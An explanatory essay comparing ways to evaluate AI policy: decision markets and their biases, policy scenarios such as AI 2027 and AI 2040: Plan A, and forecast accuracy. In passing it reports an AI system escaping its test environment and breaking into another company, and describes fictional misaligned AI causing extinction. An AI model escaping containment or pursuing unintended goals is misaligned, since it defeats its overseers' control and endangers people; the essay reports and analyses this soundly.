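Hanson proposes holding a separate market just before each possible decision, with three options: flip A, flip B, or wait. In that market, A would be worth 60 cents and B 59. If the organiser can wait for the reveal, waiting is worth 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.6, or about 84 cents, and is the best choice. B's high price in the original market mostly reflected the value of choosing later with better information.

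Dynomight and Bailey together showed that a decision market can rank options wrongly even when its traders are sensible and its prices determine the outcome. Hanson showed that both coin examples depend on information arriving between price and decision. None of them has measured how large the bias would be for real policies. Hanson draws a range of possible relations between the two outcomes and concludes that serious cases are rare, but AI laws may be among the exceptions because alarming events make such laws more likely.

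Traders with different private information pose a harder problem for Hanson, because to any one trader, other people's later orders are also news that arrives before the decision. But a trader whose own order would lift B into first place can't count on a refund and has to consider what B is really worth, which should reduce the bias near the close. Bailey's test can't show by how much, because by then everyone knew which kind of coin B was.

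The remedies would also be hard for a government to carry out. If officials have secret intelligence that an incident has happened, traders without it will still price the treaty contracts at 33 and 19 cents on the morning of the vote. Letting the officials trade would correct the prices, but would also give them a financial stake in the events they are supposed to manage. A price that is reliable only just before the vote comes too late to help anyone decide, years earlier, which treaties to draft.

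### Why the highest price can't always win

Bias can also come from traders who set out to influence the decision. In 2010 the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm formalised the problem for a decision-maker who always takes the option with the best forecast. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues give the example of a manager hiring one of two software developers. The market gives developer A a 60 percent chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80 percent chance. An expert agrees with the market about B but believes A's chance is 70 percent.

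Suppose the manager pays the expert $10,000 times any reduction in squared error, a common way to reward honest forecasts. Raising the forecast for A from 60 to 70 percent then earns the expert an average of 10,000 × 0.1² = $100, but only if the manager hires A. If the expert is honest about both candidates, B stays ahead, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing for correcting the forecast for A. If the expert also lowers the forecast for B to 65 percent, the manager hires A and the expert earns the average of $100. Lying about B doesn't reduce the payment, because nobody will find out how B would have done.

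*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) tested this in simulations where software agents learned how to report by trial and error. Most ended up reporting much as they would under a random rule, but some learned to selectively understate an option's prospects, roughly as Othman and Sandholm expected.

Chen and colleagues proved that strictly honest incentives require every option to have some chance of being chosen. If an option's chance is zero, an expert can say anything about it without affecting the expected payment. They also showed how to build a market that works. The organiser takes an ordinary scoring rule and divides each payment by the probability of the option chosen. Unlikely options then pay large amounts on the rare occasions when the organiser picks them, and the probabilities cancel:

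expected payment for option a = P(a) × score(a) / P(a) = score(a)

The expert can no longer gain by changing which option wins.

### A choice that is random 5 percent of the time

Suppose the manager hires the developer with the higher forecast 95 percent of the time and tosses a coin between the two otherwise. The favourite has a 97.5 percent chance and the other developer 2.5 percent. The table gives the expert's average earnings:

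| How the manager hires and pays | The expert is honest | The expert lowers B to 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Always the higher forecast, ordinary payments | $0 | $100 |
| 5% random, ordinary payments | $2.50 | $92 |
| 5% random, payments divided by the chance of hiring | $100 | −$125 |

Random hiring alone barely changes the incentive to lie. Scaling the payments removes that incentive, because the lie about B now costs the full $225 in expectation.

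Individual payments can be far larger than the averages. On the rare occasions when the manager hires A despite the honest forecast, the expert gains $28,000 if A finishes on time and owes $52,000 if not. If the manager chooses at random only 1 percent of the time, these amounts rise to $140,000 and $260,000, and they grow without limit as that share approaches zero. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest setting the hiring probabilities to fit a budget. If the manager can afford at most $14,000 for a correction that would ordinarily pay $700, A's chance of being hired must be at least 5 percent.

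Few people would take part in a market where they might owe $52,000. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, design a contract that people buy outright, so they can't lose more than they paid. When the manager has a 2.5 percent chance of hiring A, the contract on A pays $40 if A is hired and succeeds. An expert who gives A a 70 percent chance of success values it at 70 cents (0.025 × 0.7 × $40). Buyers get no refund if the manager hires B. This design moves the risk to the organiser, who would owe $400,000 on 10,000 such contracts if A were hired and succeeded, and who can't know beforehand how many people will buy. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers could take on some of it.

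These results apply to an expert who cares only about the payments and makes one report at a time. Someone who trades repeatedly might mislead other traders early in order to profit later. Chen and colleagues also do not account for traders who have a stake in the decision itself, which is a large omission for AI policy. A developer that would lose billions of dollars under a cap on compute could afford to lose millions trying to sway the market used to decide on it.

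*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists alternatives to random choice, including compensation rules and proxy outcomes. It also describes paying advisers according to how well things turn out after the action they recommend, which rewards them for naming the best action without requiring honest probabilities for the others. A proxy is an outcome that people can observe before the choice or regardless of which option is chosen, and *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) aims to replace random decisions with proxies. For an AI treaty, traders might bet on what an expert panel will conclude about both branches a month before the vote. But the prices would then predict the panel's opinion, including any mistakes in it.

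### Rolling dice for an AI policy

Dynomight describes a simpler scheme that also fixes the confounding. The decision-maker rolls a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, the exchange cancels all the bets, and the decision-maker can use the prices freely. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and a coin toss determines the decision. Since the bets count only when the decision is random, the contracts in the treaty example should trade at the causal answers, 15.5 and 25 cents.

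In theory, the scheme adds little risk. The coin has a 2.5 percent chance of picking the worse option, so if the treaty really cuts the risk by 9.5 points, the scheme adds an average of 0.24 points. A government would benefit overall if the market raised its chance of choosing correctly by more than 2.5 percentage points.

*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, a forum post, proposes making the choice at random only 0.1 percent of the time. This further reduces the harm from random choices, but traders can then profit from their research in only one of every thousand markets. The post therefore suggests making the stakes a thousand times larger. A $10,000 subsidy would become $10 million, which the sponsor would almost always get back, and an insurer might provide the $10 million for slightly more than $10,000. Commenters point out that someone has to tie up the money in the meantime,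 though an organiser could run 1,000 markets together and let traders use the same money in all of them. They also worry that someone could manipulate prices at little cost, since the bets would almost never count. The post replies that larger stakes would attract larger bets against the manipulator.

For major AI policies, the main obstacle is that nobody would believe a promise to let a die roll decide. Chen and colleagues make this point with the example of a manager who would have to hire the slower developer even after seeing the forecasts. A legislature would have to ban large training runs, or refuse to ban them, because of a die roll, and then defend the result to voters and courts. Traders might also expect a quick repeal, as panel members might if asked about a law made by coin toss.

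A government can also only randomise its own choices. An American market could include a coin toss over American export rules, but not over whether Beijing lets the chips in, which turned out to matter more for the H200. Randomising a treaty decision would require several governments to accept the same toss. The list of options can also distort the result. If an organiser lists a six-month pause, a one-year pause and no pause as separate options, giving each an equal chance makes a pause twice as likely as no pause.

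Hanson suggests a milder rule, in which an organisation randomly rejects 5 percent of the changes it would otherwise have accepted. This avoids imposing unwanted policies, but the contract must be conditional on a random rejection, not just on the change not happening. In the treaty example, random rejections would make up only about 1 percent of the cases without a treaty, so the price of an ordinary no-treaty contract would rise only from 19.2 to 19.6 cents. A contract conditional on a random rejection would trade at about 51 cents. The treaty contract trades at 33 cents, so the comparison correctly shows that the treaty lowers the risk in cases where governments want to sign it.

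That rule suits an organisation that considers hundreds of proposals, such as a research funder. Dynomight suggests a similar approach for expensive experiments. A sponsor would open markets on the results of 100 proposed trials, run 5 at random to settle the bets, and use the prices to choose which of the others to fund. An AI regulator could use this approach for decisions it makes often, such as which developers to audit first or which of two reporting forms to require. The regulator would learn something about enforcement, but not what would happen under a worldwide halt.

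*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* also argues that real institutions already behave somewhat randomly, so ordinary prices partly reflect a policy's causal effect. That follows only if officials' mistakes are unrelated to the outcome, which is unlikely when an AI law passes unexpectedly.

### Markets on AI policy

Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) reports that Polymarket and Kalshi, two public exchanges where people bet real money, together handle billions of dollars a month. That total covers every subject, so it doesn't measure informed trading on AI laws. Metaculus collects forecasts instead of trades, and Manifold lets users open markets on almost anything but uses play money. Hanson and Dynomight argue about markets on coins, chief executives and a no-fly zone, none of which concern AI policy.

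A conditional market on a major AI law would have trouble attracting money even if an exchange opened one. The pause on frontier training that FutureSearch asked about, for example, has a 1.5 percent chance of passing. Suppose a contract on a billion-dollar AI disaster if the pause passes costs 52 cents, and a trader has good reason to think it is worth 62. Since the trade is cancelled if the pause doesn't pass, the expected profit is 0.015 × 10 cents, or 0.15 cents. If the exchange holds the 52 cents for a year before cancelling, the trader gives up about 2 cents of interest at 4 percent, which is more than the expected profit from correcting the price.

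A different kind of contract avoids most of that loss. Hanson, in *Conditional Markets*, splits each dollar into two claims, one that pays $1 if the policy passes and one that pays $1 if it fails. Traders then pay for contracts with claims on the policy passing. If each of these claims costs 1.5 cents, buying the same contract ties up only 0.52 × 1.5 = 0.78 cents, and an expected profit of 0.15 cents is an excellent return. But to make an average of $1,000, the trader would need to buy about 667,000 contracts and find people willing to sell that many at the wrong price.

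Sponsors can supply the other side of the trade. *How AI will save prediction markets* describes them as buyers of information, who should pay no more than it is worth to them. The market needs a minimum amount of money to attract informed traders, and that minimum is higher when the information is harder to get. If the minimum exceeds what the information is worth to any sponsor, nobody will fund the market.

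A sponsor can limit its losses by using an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and adjusts its price after each order. With the common logarithmic rule, a program that starts at 50 cents can lose at most 0.69 times an amount the sponsor sets, so setting $1 million limits the loss to $693,000. In a market conditional on the pause, which has a 1.5 percent chance of passing, the sponsor would lose money only if the pause passed, so its expected cost is at most about $10,400. Traders as a group can't expect to earn more than that from the sponsor, and it won't pay for much research. To offer them the same reward as an unconditional market, the sponsor would have to make the subsidy about 67 times as large. The larger subsidy would resemble the scaled payments in Chen and colleagues' design, but it wouldn't remove the confounding, because Congress would still be deciding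 for its own reasons.

Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh (2026), in *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, propose that AI companies, large technology firms and philanthropists fund markets on AI's effects on the world. They would focus these markets on events that people can learn about by gathering information, and where that information would improve decisions. They argue that individuals, companies and governments are already making choices that depend on AI's effects, with or without good forecasts.

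The proposal would help some of these people more than others. A student choosing a career mainly needs to know how many junior programmers companies will hire in 2030. The student's choice won't change that number, so an ordinary market is enough. A legislature considering a tax on AI might change it, so it has to compare hiring with and without the tax. That requires conditional contracts, with all their problems. Funding can attract better-informed traders and bring prices closer to the true conditional probabilities, but it can't make those probabilities measure the tax's causal effect.

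A sponsor interested in policy would do better to fund conditional markets on decisions with a fixed date, a realistic chance of going either way, and an outcome people can check within a year or two. A scheduled ruling on a chip export licence, followed by a count of the chips delivered, would nearly meet these criteria. The sponsor could publish only the prices from the last hours before the ruling, when officials are least likely to know something traders don't.

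## Written scenarios that compare policies

A written scenario describes one possible future step by step, often year by year, and a reader can object to any of the steps. It has to include what goes wrong and when. An official who sees a treaty contract trading at 33 cents doesn't learn which problems traders expect, or when they expect them.

Scenario writers compare policies in two ways. Some write several futures that differ in how AI and the wider world develop, and leave out the reader's decision so the reader can try the same policy in each. Others write the policy into the story and work out what happens next.

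### Scenarios that leave the policy out

The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, from June 2026, is of the first kind. It starts with six critical uncertainties, open questions whose answers would greatly change the future, and combines different answers into five scenarios. None includes a policy response by the UK, so an official considering a licence for AI developers can ask how it would work in each. If the licence helps in four scenarios but does harm in the fifth, the official can redesign it or watch for signs that the fifth is coming true.

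Including a British policy response in the scenarios would undermine this exercise. If one scenario turned out well because ministers had already acted, further policy would look unnecessary in it. Leaving out only British policy suits British officials, who can take American and Chinese decisions as given. An American official would need scenarios that leave out American policy instead.

Five scenarios cover very little of what could happen. Six uncertainties with just two possible outcomes each would produce 64 combinations, and a policy that did well in five of them could fail in many of the other 59. Officials can use five scenarios to find a policy's weaknesses, but not to estimate its average effect.

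The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, also wrote five scenarios. Its staff worked on them from August 2024 to April 2025, starting from 25 parameters, and outside experts commented on drafts in structured sessions. Its *Advanced AI possible futures* uses the scenarios to identify where societies need to become more resilient. It also concludes that there is no business-as-usual future, because even wide use of existing AI would change work and culture. That may well be right, but it is as much a judgement built into the scenarios as a finding from them.

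### The two endings of *AI 2027*

The best-known scenario of the second kind is *AI 2027* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, which said it was aiming for predictive accuracy and not recommending anything. A fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI agents to automate most of its research by mid-2027, and China steals one of its models. OpenBrain then builds Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, and finds signs that Agent-4 may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers didn't intend. With a Chinese rival about two months behind, OpenBrain has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

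In the "race" ending, humanity dies out. In the "slowdown" ending, as TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025) summarises it, the US government centralises compute and brings in outside oversight. Outside researchers join the alignment work, and OpenBrain switches to models whose reasoning people can read. The company ends up with a superintelligence that obeys a committee of company leaders and government officials. China's AI is weaker and misaligned, and the United States offers China resources in space in return for cooperation.

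Both endings share the same history up to the decision about Agent-4, which makes them a better comparison than Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, where several policies differ from the start. But at least four things change together after the split, so a reader can't tell whether the pause, the oversight, the extra researchers or the readable reasoning prevented the disaster. The writers also decided that alignment would succeed in one ending and fail in the other. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, compares the slowdown ending to a "hail mary pass", written to show that a good outcome is possible in theory.

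### *AI 2040: Plan A*

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that shows what the group recommends. In it, the United States and China make a verified deal that delays superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best humans at everything, from 2030 to 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the scenario's ground rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Under these rules, the American government makes only good choices, while all other governments follow their own interests and try to thwart America when that benefits them.

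| Period | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | Congress passes a modest transparency law. A series of AI scares makes AI the main issue in the presidential election. |
| 2029 | The president makes a deal with China. The two governments control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them to data centres that both can inspect. |
| Early 2030s | Companies train better models in these data centres, under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together. They publish their research, but not the finished models. |
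| Mid-2030s | Both countries stop at AI that matches top human experts. They keep it under guard and put it to work on alignment. |
| 2040 | Once they are confident that AI is aligned, governments give it the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows. |

The president in the story has five options. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, described them to Lawfare in August 2026, starting with the one that slows AI least. Plan D is to race. Plan C is to slow down by a few months, using up America's lead over China. Plan B adds attempts to hold China back, from strict export controls to sabotage. Plan A is the deal, and Plan S is to shut down frontier development.

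In support of the deal, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, mainly because most are in enormous data centres, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The scenario ends in 2040 partly because of the second estimate and partly because agreements between rivals tend to break down. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026.

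If the deal broke down, both countries would have far more compute than when they signed it, and could race faster than before. Plan A therefore makes the new data centres easy to destroy, and they are meant to be destroyed if the deal ends. The United States builds its own in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, with kill switches that the other side controls.

Life would still change quickly during the slowdown. According to an interview with Kokotajlo for the charity 80,000 Hours (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), only 8 percent of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037, and governments limit economic growth to one doubling a year.

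### How likely its authors think it is

According to Rodriguez and Cox, the authors put the probability of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 percent. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports individual estimates of 3 to 15 percent, and the project's estimate that such a deal would have a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. After an OpenAI system escaped from its test environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, Kokotajlo raised his estimate for Plan A from 15 to 18 percent, according to Lawfare's host. Even at 18 percent, the chance that governments adopt the deal and it lasts ten years without serious impairment is about 9 percent (0.18 × 0.52).

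If the risk of collapse is constant, it is about 6.3 percent a year, and a deal would have a 4 percent chance of lasting 50 years. The main argument for Plan A over Plan S is that if a halt is likely to fail within a generation, governments need to gain something from it before it fails.

The rise from 15 to 18 percent also shows, on a small scale, the confounding in the earlier treaty example, because an alarming incident made a deal more likely. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15 percent, and thinks that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on us. These figures suggest that the deal cuts the risk by 35 percentage points or more, but they are Kokotajlo's judgements, and the story gives no derivation for them.

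### Whether both governments would sign

Friedman's main objection is that a shared fear of AI isn't enough to produce a deal that the United States and China can both accept. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would most resist. A deal that preserved a large American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Better inspections don't solve this problem, because they can show whether a country is keeping its promises but don't give it a reason to make them.

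A simple calculation with mostly invented numbers shows when this objection succeeds. Suppose each government values a future by the chance of avoiding catastrophe times its own share of the power and wealth that follow. With the deal, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 85 percent, as Kokotajlo estimates. A government then signs only if its share under the deal is at least

(chance of avoiding catastrophe in a race × its share after a race) / 0.85

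| What the governments expect from a race | Least the US accepts | Least China accepts | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% risk of catastrophe; otherwise the US gets 80% and China 20% | 47% | 12% | An even split works |
| 20% risk; otherwise the US gets 80% and China 20% | 75% | 19% | Only a split that strongly favours the US |
| 20% risk; the US expects 80% for itself, China expects 50% | 75% | 47% | None |

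Friedman's objection describes the case in the second row, where a deal exists but it isn't Plan A, because the United States can hardly publish all its research and keep three quarters of the benefits. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, written by an evaluator at METR, makes the same point more sympathetically. Open research would let outsiders see directly whether a company was breaking a safety rule, whereas evaluators now have to justify every piece of information they want to publish. But the US government would have to force its most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the country would lose much of its lead over China. The evaluator expects a weaker system based on outside audits instead.

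The third row corresponds to an objection in the forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*. China leads the United States in batteries, industrial robots, electricity production and much else, and may not believe that being eight months behind in AI would ruin it. A co-author of the scenario replied that China would have much less reason to want a deal if it caught up or failed to see the danger, but that the United States would then have more. In the calculation, this is correct only if the United States recognizes that China is in that position. If both sides expect an even split after a race, each accepts 47 percent and the deal works again, but it still fails if the United States expects to win.

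Perceived danger has an even larger effect. In the third row, both sides expect a risk of 50 percent instead of 20. The minimum shares fall to 47 and 29 percent, so an even split becomes possible even though the two still disagree about who would win. The AI Futures Project's bet that scares will bring governments together is therefore reasonable, provided that both governments draw the same lesson. Friedman doubts that they would, since Chinese leaders might fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control to an arrangement that exposes sensitive research and limits the Communist Party's power.

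The same forum post criticizes the deal for having no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the technique, but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other, and China gives way. The post argues that governments usually sign agreements to avoid such contests, and would be especially reluctant to enter one in which either side can wreck the other's economy. The author who replied said that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal, but that even case-by-case bargaining with open research would be better than the current situation.

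Another critic, Séb Krier, thinks that the plan fixes too much in advance and leaves too little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, argues the opposite. The scenario is too loose, at least about how countries would settle disputes.

In the scenario, American law doesn't change in any important way until the deal with China. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, partly because Chinese progress depends heavily on copying American progress. Slowing American progress would then also slow Chinese progress, as in the model of copying in *Agreements Have a Clock*.

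### Limiting algorithms or chips

Plan A restricts new algorithms but lets the world's compute keep growing, about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with firewood. If the deal collapsed, that compute could drive an intelligence explosion, the runaway acceleration of AI progress that the deal was meant to prevent.

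How much faster the explosion would be depends on how much research speeds up with each tenfold increase in compute. Davidson uses a factor of about 5. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the factor was about 3, while the project's estimate for a tenfold cut in compute implies 6, if the same factor applies to increases. The table shows how long an explosion would last if it would have taken a year with the compute of 2030.

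| Speed-up from ten times the compute | If the deal collapses in 2033 | If it collapses in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6 weeks | 4 to 5 days |
| 5 times | 2 weeks | 14 hours |
| 6 times | 10 days | 7 hours |

The hours are very uncertain because they extrapolate a rough estimate across a ten-thousandfold increase in compute, but the problem is serious even in the top row.

The AI Futures Project's answer is the plan to destroy the new data centres. Davidson doubts that governments would go through with it. A country that destroyed its rival's data centres would lose its own in retaliation, so the fear that prevents attacks in a nuclear standoff would here stop each side from carrying out its threat. By the late 2030s, an attacker would also have to destroy factories and robots, which make up most of the physical economy by then.

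Davidson tentatively favours starting instead with a ban on new chip factories and data centres, while letting software improve slowly. If that proved unsafe, governments could add chips later, whereas moving from Plan A to a limit on chips would mean destroying equipment worth trillions of dollars. The drawbacks are that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and that a large model that reasons in readable text is probably safer than a small, efficient one that doesn't.

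In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter prefers limits on chips to rules on training methods, because regulators would have to judge a stream of small, seemingly harmless changes to those methods while companies copied them from one another within weeks. The commenter thinks that rules on training methods could slow progress by a factor of two at most, and trusts governments more to control chips and the machines that make them. If governments dismantled the whole supply chain, it might take 10 to 20 years to rebuild, so the collapse of a treaty would not lead straight to a race. One author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project would matter more if nobody else had much compute.

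The AI Futures Project has moved somewhat closer to its critics' position. Its *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* says that a version based mainly on limiting compute would be easier to enforce, and asks someone to write it. The critics seem to be right about enforcement. The remaining question is whether AI built with more compute is so much easier to align that it justifies the extra danger, and neither side has good evidence on that.

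### If superintelligence is further away

In Plan A, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if there is no deal. That is the median estimate of Thomas Larsen, who led the project. Kokotajlo expects it sooner. The journalist Timothy Lee, whom Mowshowitz quotes, finds the scenario implausible and describes "an epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and people who don't. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence is probably close, but agrees that anyone who doesn't think so should oppose the plan.

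If AI would have progressed more slowly without the policy, the ceiling on capability would not restrict any system for years. Companies would still have lost their trade secrets, and countries would still have moved their data centres abroad. A reader of Astral Codex Ten adds that a slowdown would delay useful inventions while other dangers, such as falling fertility, continued.

Davidson raises a worse possibility, in which the deal creates the danger. Suppose that without a deal there would be no intelligence explosion and the risk of extinction would be 10 percent. Suppose also that the deal removes all risk if it lasts, but has a 48 percent chance of collapsing. The deal then does more harm than good if a collapse raises the risk above about 21 percent, because 48 percent of 21 percent is about 10 percent. If the risk without a deal were 50 percent, the deal would be slightly better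 than no deal even if a collapse meant certain extinction. The case for Plan A therefore depends on the risk without a deal at least as much as on anything in the story.

Events since July make the slow baseline less likely, at least for the next few years. METR estimated in November that time horizons double every 3.6 months, which is hard to reconcile with stalled progress. But the estimate doesn't show that AI will soon be nearly all-powerful, the claim Lee disputes.

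### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project wrote Plan A as a story partly to test it. The project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends that anyone with a policy proposal write a plausible scenario in which the proposal improves outcomes. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether every government and company has already done whatever best serves its interests. If the writer can't produce such a scenario, the proposal is probably flawed.

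The project's own example comes from an early draft of Plan A. The writers wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. They then noticed that a robust agreement would require each side to check what the other's data centres were doing, and that much of the technology for this didn't exist. So they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and changed their recommendations for what governments should do now.

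A list of principles could easily have hidden that gap, because "verified agreement" sounds complete until someone has to write a scene showing the inspections. But the gap is much easier to fill in a story than in reality. The scenario goes from prototypes to worldwide inspections in about three years, while Friedman notes that, by the project's own assessment, core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule.

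Friedman also argues that a story can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. Plan A assumes a wise American government, so it doesn't have to explain how a president would get the deal through Congress and the courts. It tests China's reactions and the engineering, but not the domestic politics, which may be the hardest part. One reader of the announcement pointed out that the scenario never considers whether the government would take over the AI companies, which an angry electorate might well demand.

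Richard Ngo, a researcher who commented on drafts, calls the approach "selective optimism". Readers can't easily tell which events are predictions and which are only hopes. The project's supplement separates the two, but most readers of a story won't consult it.

The people who write a plan are also poorly placed to find its faults. Kokotajlo would like officials to go further and play out such plans against opponents, as in tabletop exercises. Kokotajlo's example is a Japanese war game held before the Battle of Midway in 1942. The officer playing the Americans had a fleet waiting to the north and wrecked the Japanese force. The game had exposed the plan's weak point, but the planners dismissed the result because they believed, wrongly, that the Americans didn't know they were coming.

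### What added detail does to a story

Each event a writer adds makes a scenario less likely to come true exactly as written. If a scenario has 20 steps and each has a 90 percent chance of following from the last, the whole scenario has a 12 percent chance. Yet readers tend to find a scenario more likely as events are added. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group for the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although every future with both events also includes a break.

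The AI Futures Project acknowledges this problem. People rate easily imagined events as more likely, and describing a future in detail makes it easier for the writer to imagine. A story also presents guesses and near-certainties in the same way, because it doesn't give the probability of each event, such as the United States nationalising AI. The project tries to address this by writing many scenarios with different starting points. That should help, but the scenarios it has finished have taken a lot of work, and readers remember the most vivid one.

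A policy may still be worth adopting even if the exact story written about it is unlikely. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research who helped with Plan A, says Plan A would still do good if governments carried it out only partly or badly. To know how much good, a policymaker would need to average over all the ways the deal could go, including the 48 percent chance that it falls apart. The story describes only one of those ways, chosen because it ends well.

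Stories also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of one policy. Compared with the world that gets superintelligence in 2030, Plan A has slower progress, open research, more countries at the frontier and data centres that can be destroyed, as well as an unusually wise American government. With the government's wisdom held fixed, including or leaving out each of the four policies would give 16 scenarios. Writing the full plan and four versions that each leave out a different policy would take only five. Even those wouldn't fully separate the policies' effects, because Kokotajlo expects slower progress and open research to lead other countries to catch up. The project has asked for scenarios that change one significant part of Plan A, and those would show much more about what each policy does than another story with a different plot.

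### How climate research separates the world from the policy

Climate researchers have the same difficulty, because how much warming a carbon tax prevents depends on how populations, economies and technology would have developed without it. They deal with this by first describing that development and then adding the policy.

The five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways describe how the world could develop up to 2100 without new climate policy. They include a future of cooperation and sustainable growth and one of rivalry between regions. Modelling teams turn each pathway into figures for population, income, energy use and emissions. They then model it again with a limit on how strongly greenhouse gases may heat the planet by 2100 and assumptions about when and how countries act.

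The result is a table with a row for each world and a column for each policy. Each row shows what the policies do in one world, and each column shows how much a policy's effect depends on the world. Keywan Riahi and colleagues reported in 2017 that, with no new policy, projected annual carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 ranged from about 25 to more than 120 billion tonnes, depending on the pathway. In the world of regional rivalry, none of the models could meet a limit roughly in line with 2 degrees of warming.

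The separation doesn't stop people from misreading scenarios. For years, many studies treated a very-high-emissions scenario as the expected outcome without new policy, which Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised in *Nature* in 2020. Anchoring on one vivid story about AI is the same mistake.

Nobody appears to have built the full equivalent for AI, though parts of it exist. The Centre for Future Generations likens the first step of its method to the climate pathways. The UK government has described five possible worlds, none of which includes a British policy. The AI Futures Project has compared five policies in roughly one world and estimated how much each would slow AI. Combining sets like these would give 25 combinations of world and policy, and no one has worked out most of them, such as what Plan A would do in a world where AI progress stalls in 2028.

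Filling in the table would be harder for AI than it was for climate. Climate models share the same basic physics and an agreed measure of heating, whereas AI forecasters disagree about whether to measure progress by compute, time horizon or economic growth. Baseline conditions are also harder to separate from policy, because investors already spend according to the rules they expect. But researchers could start with a small table, taking a fast, a medium and a slow baseline from the growth models and running each one with no new limit, with a limit on chips and with a limit on algorithms.

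## How accurate these forecasts are, and how they can be tested

At most one combination of world and policy will ever happen, so most of the forecasts in such a table would never be checked against events, which is how forecasters normally learn how accurate they are. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80 percent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

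### What a score can grade

Suppose two forecasters estimate the chance that an AI model will complete year-long software tasks by the end of 2028, with and without a cap on compute:

| | With the cap | Without the cap | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 80% | −40 points |
| Forecaster B | 75% | 80% | −5 points |

Congress rejects the cap, and a model completes the tasks. Both forecasters score 0.04, although one's estimate of the cap's effect is eight times the other's.

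Scores also contain a lot of luck. If an event's true probability is q and the forecast is f, the average Brier score is

q × (1 − q) + (f − q)²

No forecaster can reduce the first part of the Brier score. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) calls the second part the excess Brier score. If the true probability q is 30 percent, a perfect forecaster averages 0.21 and someone who answers 50 percent averages 0.25. An 80 percent chance of telling the two apart would require about 165 independent questions of this kind, which is more than the number of major decisions governments make about AI.

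Forecasters can even score worse on conditional questions if they correctly estimate a policy's effect and give that as their answer. In the treaty example, a forecaster who gave the causal answers (15.5 and 25 percent) instead of the conditional ones (33 and 19 percent) would have a worse average score, by 0.032 if governments signed the treaty and by 0.003 if they didn't. A good record on conditional questions therefore doesn't show that someone can estimate a policy's effect.

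### The record on AI progress

Baseline forecasts are easier to check. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by 2025. The table shows the probabilities that participants gave to four AI results that happened.

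| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On these forecasts, the superforecasters had an average Brier score of about 0.82 and the experts about 0.58, both far worse than answering 50 percent every time. The comparison is a little unfair, because scoring only events that happened favours anyone who gives high probabilities. The four misses also largely share one cause, which is that language models improved faster than people expected.

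The participants made the opposite mistake about green technology, overestimating its progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Raising all their forecasts of technical progress would therefore have made some less accurate.

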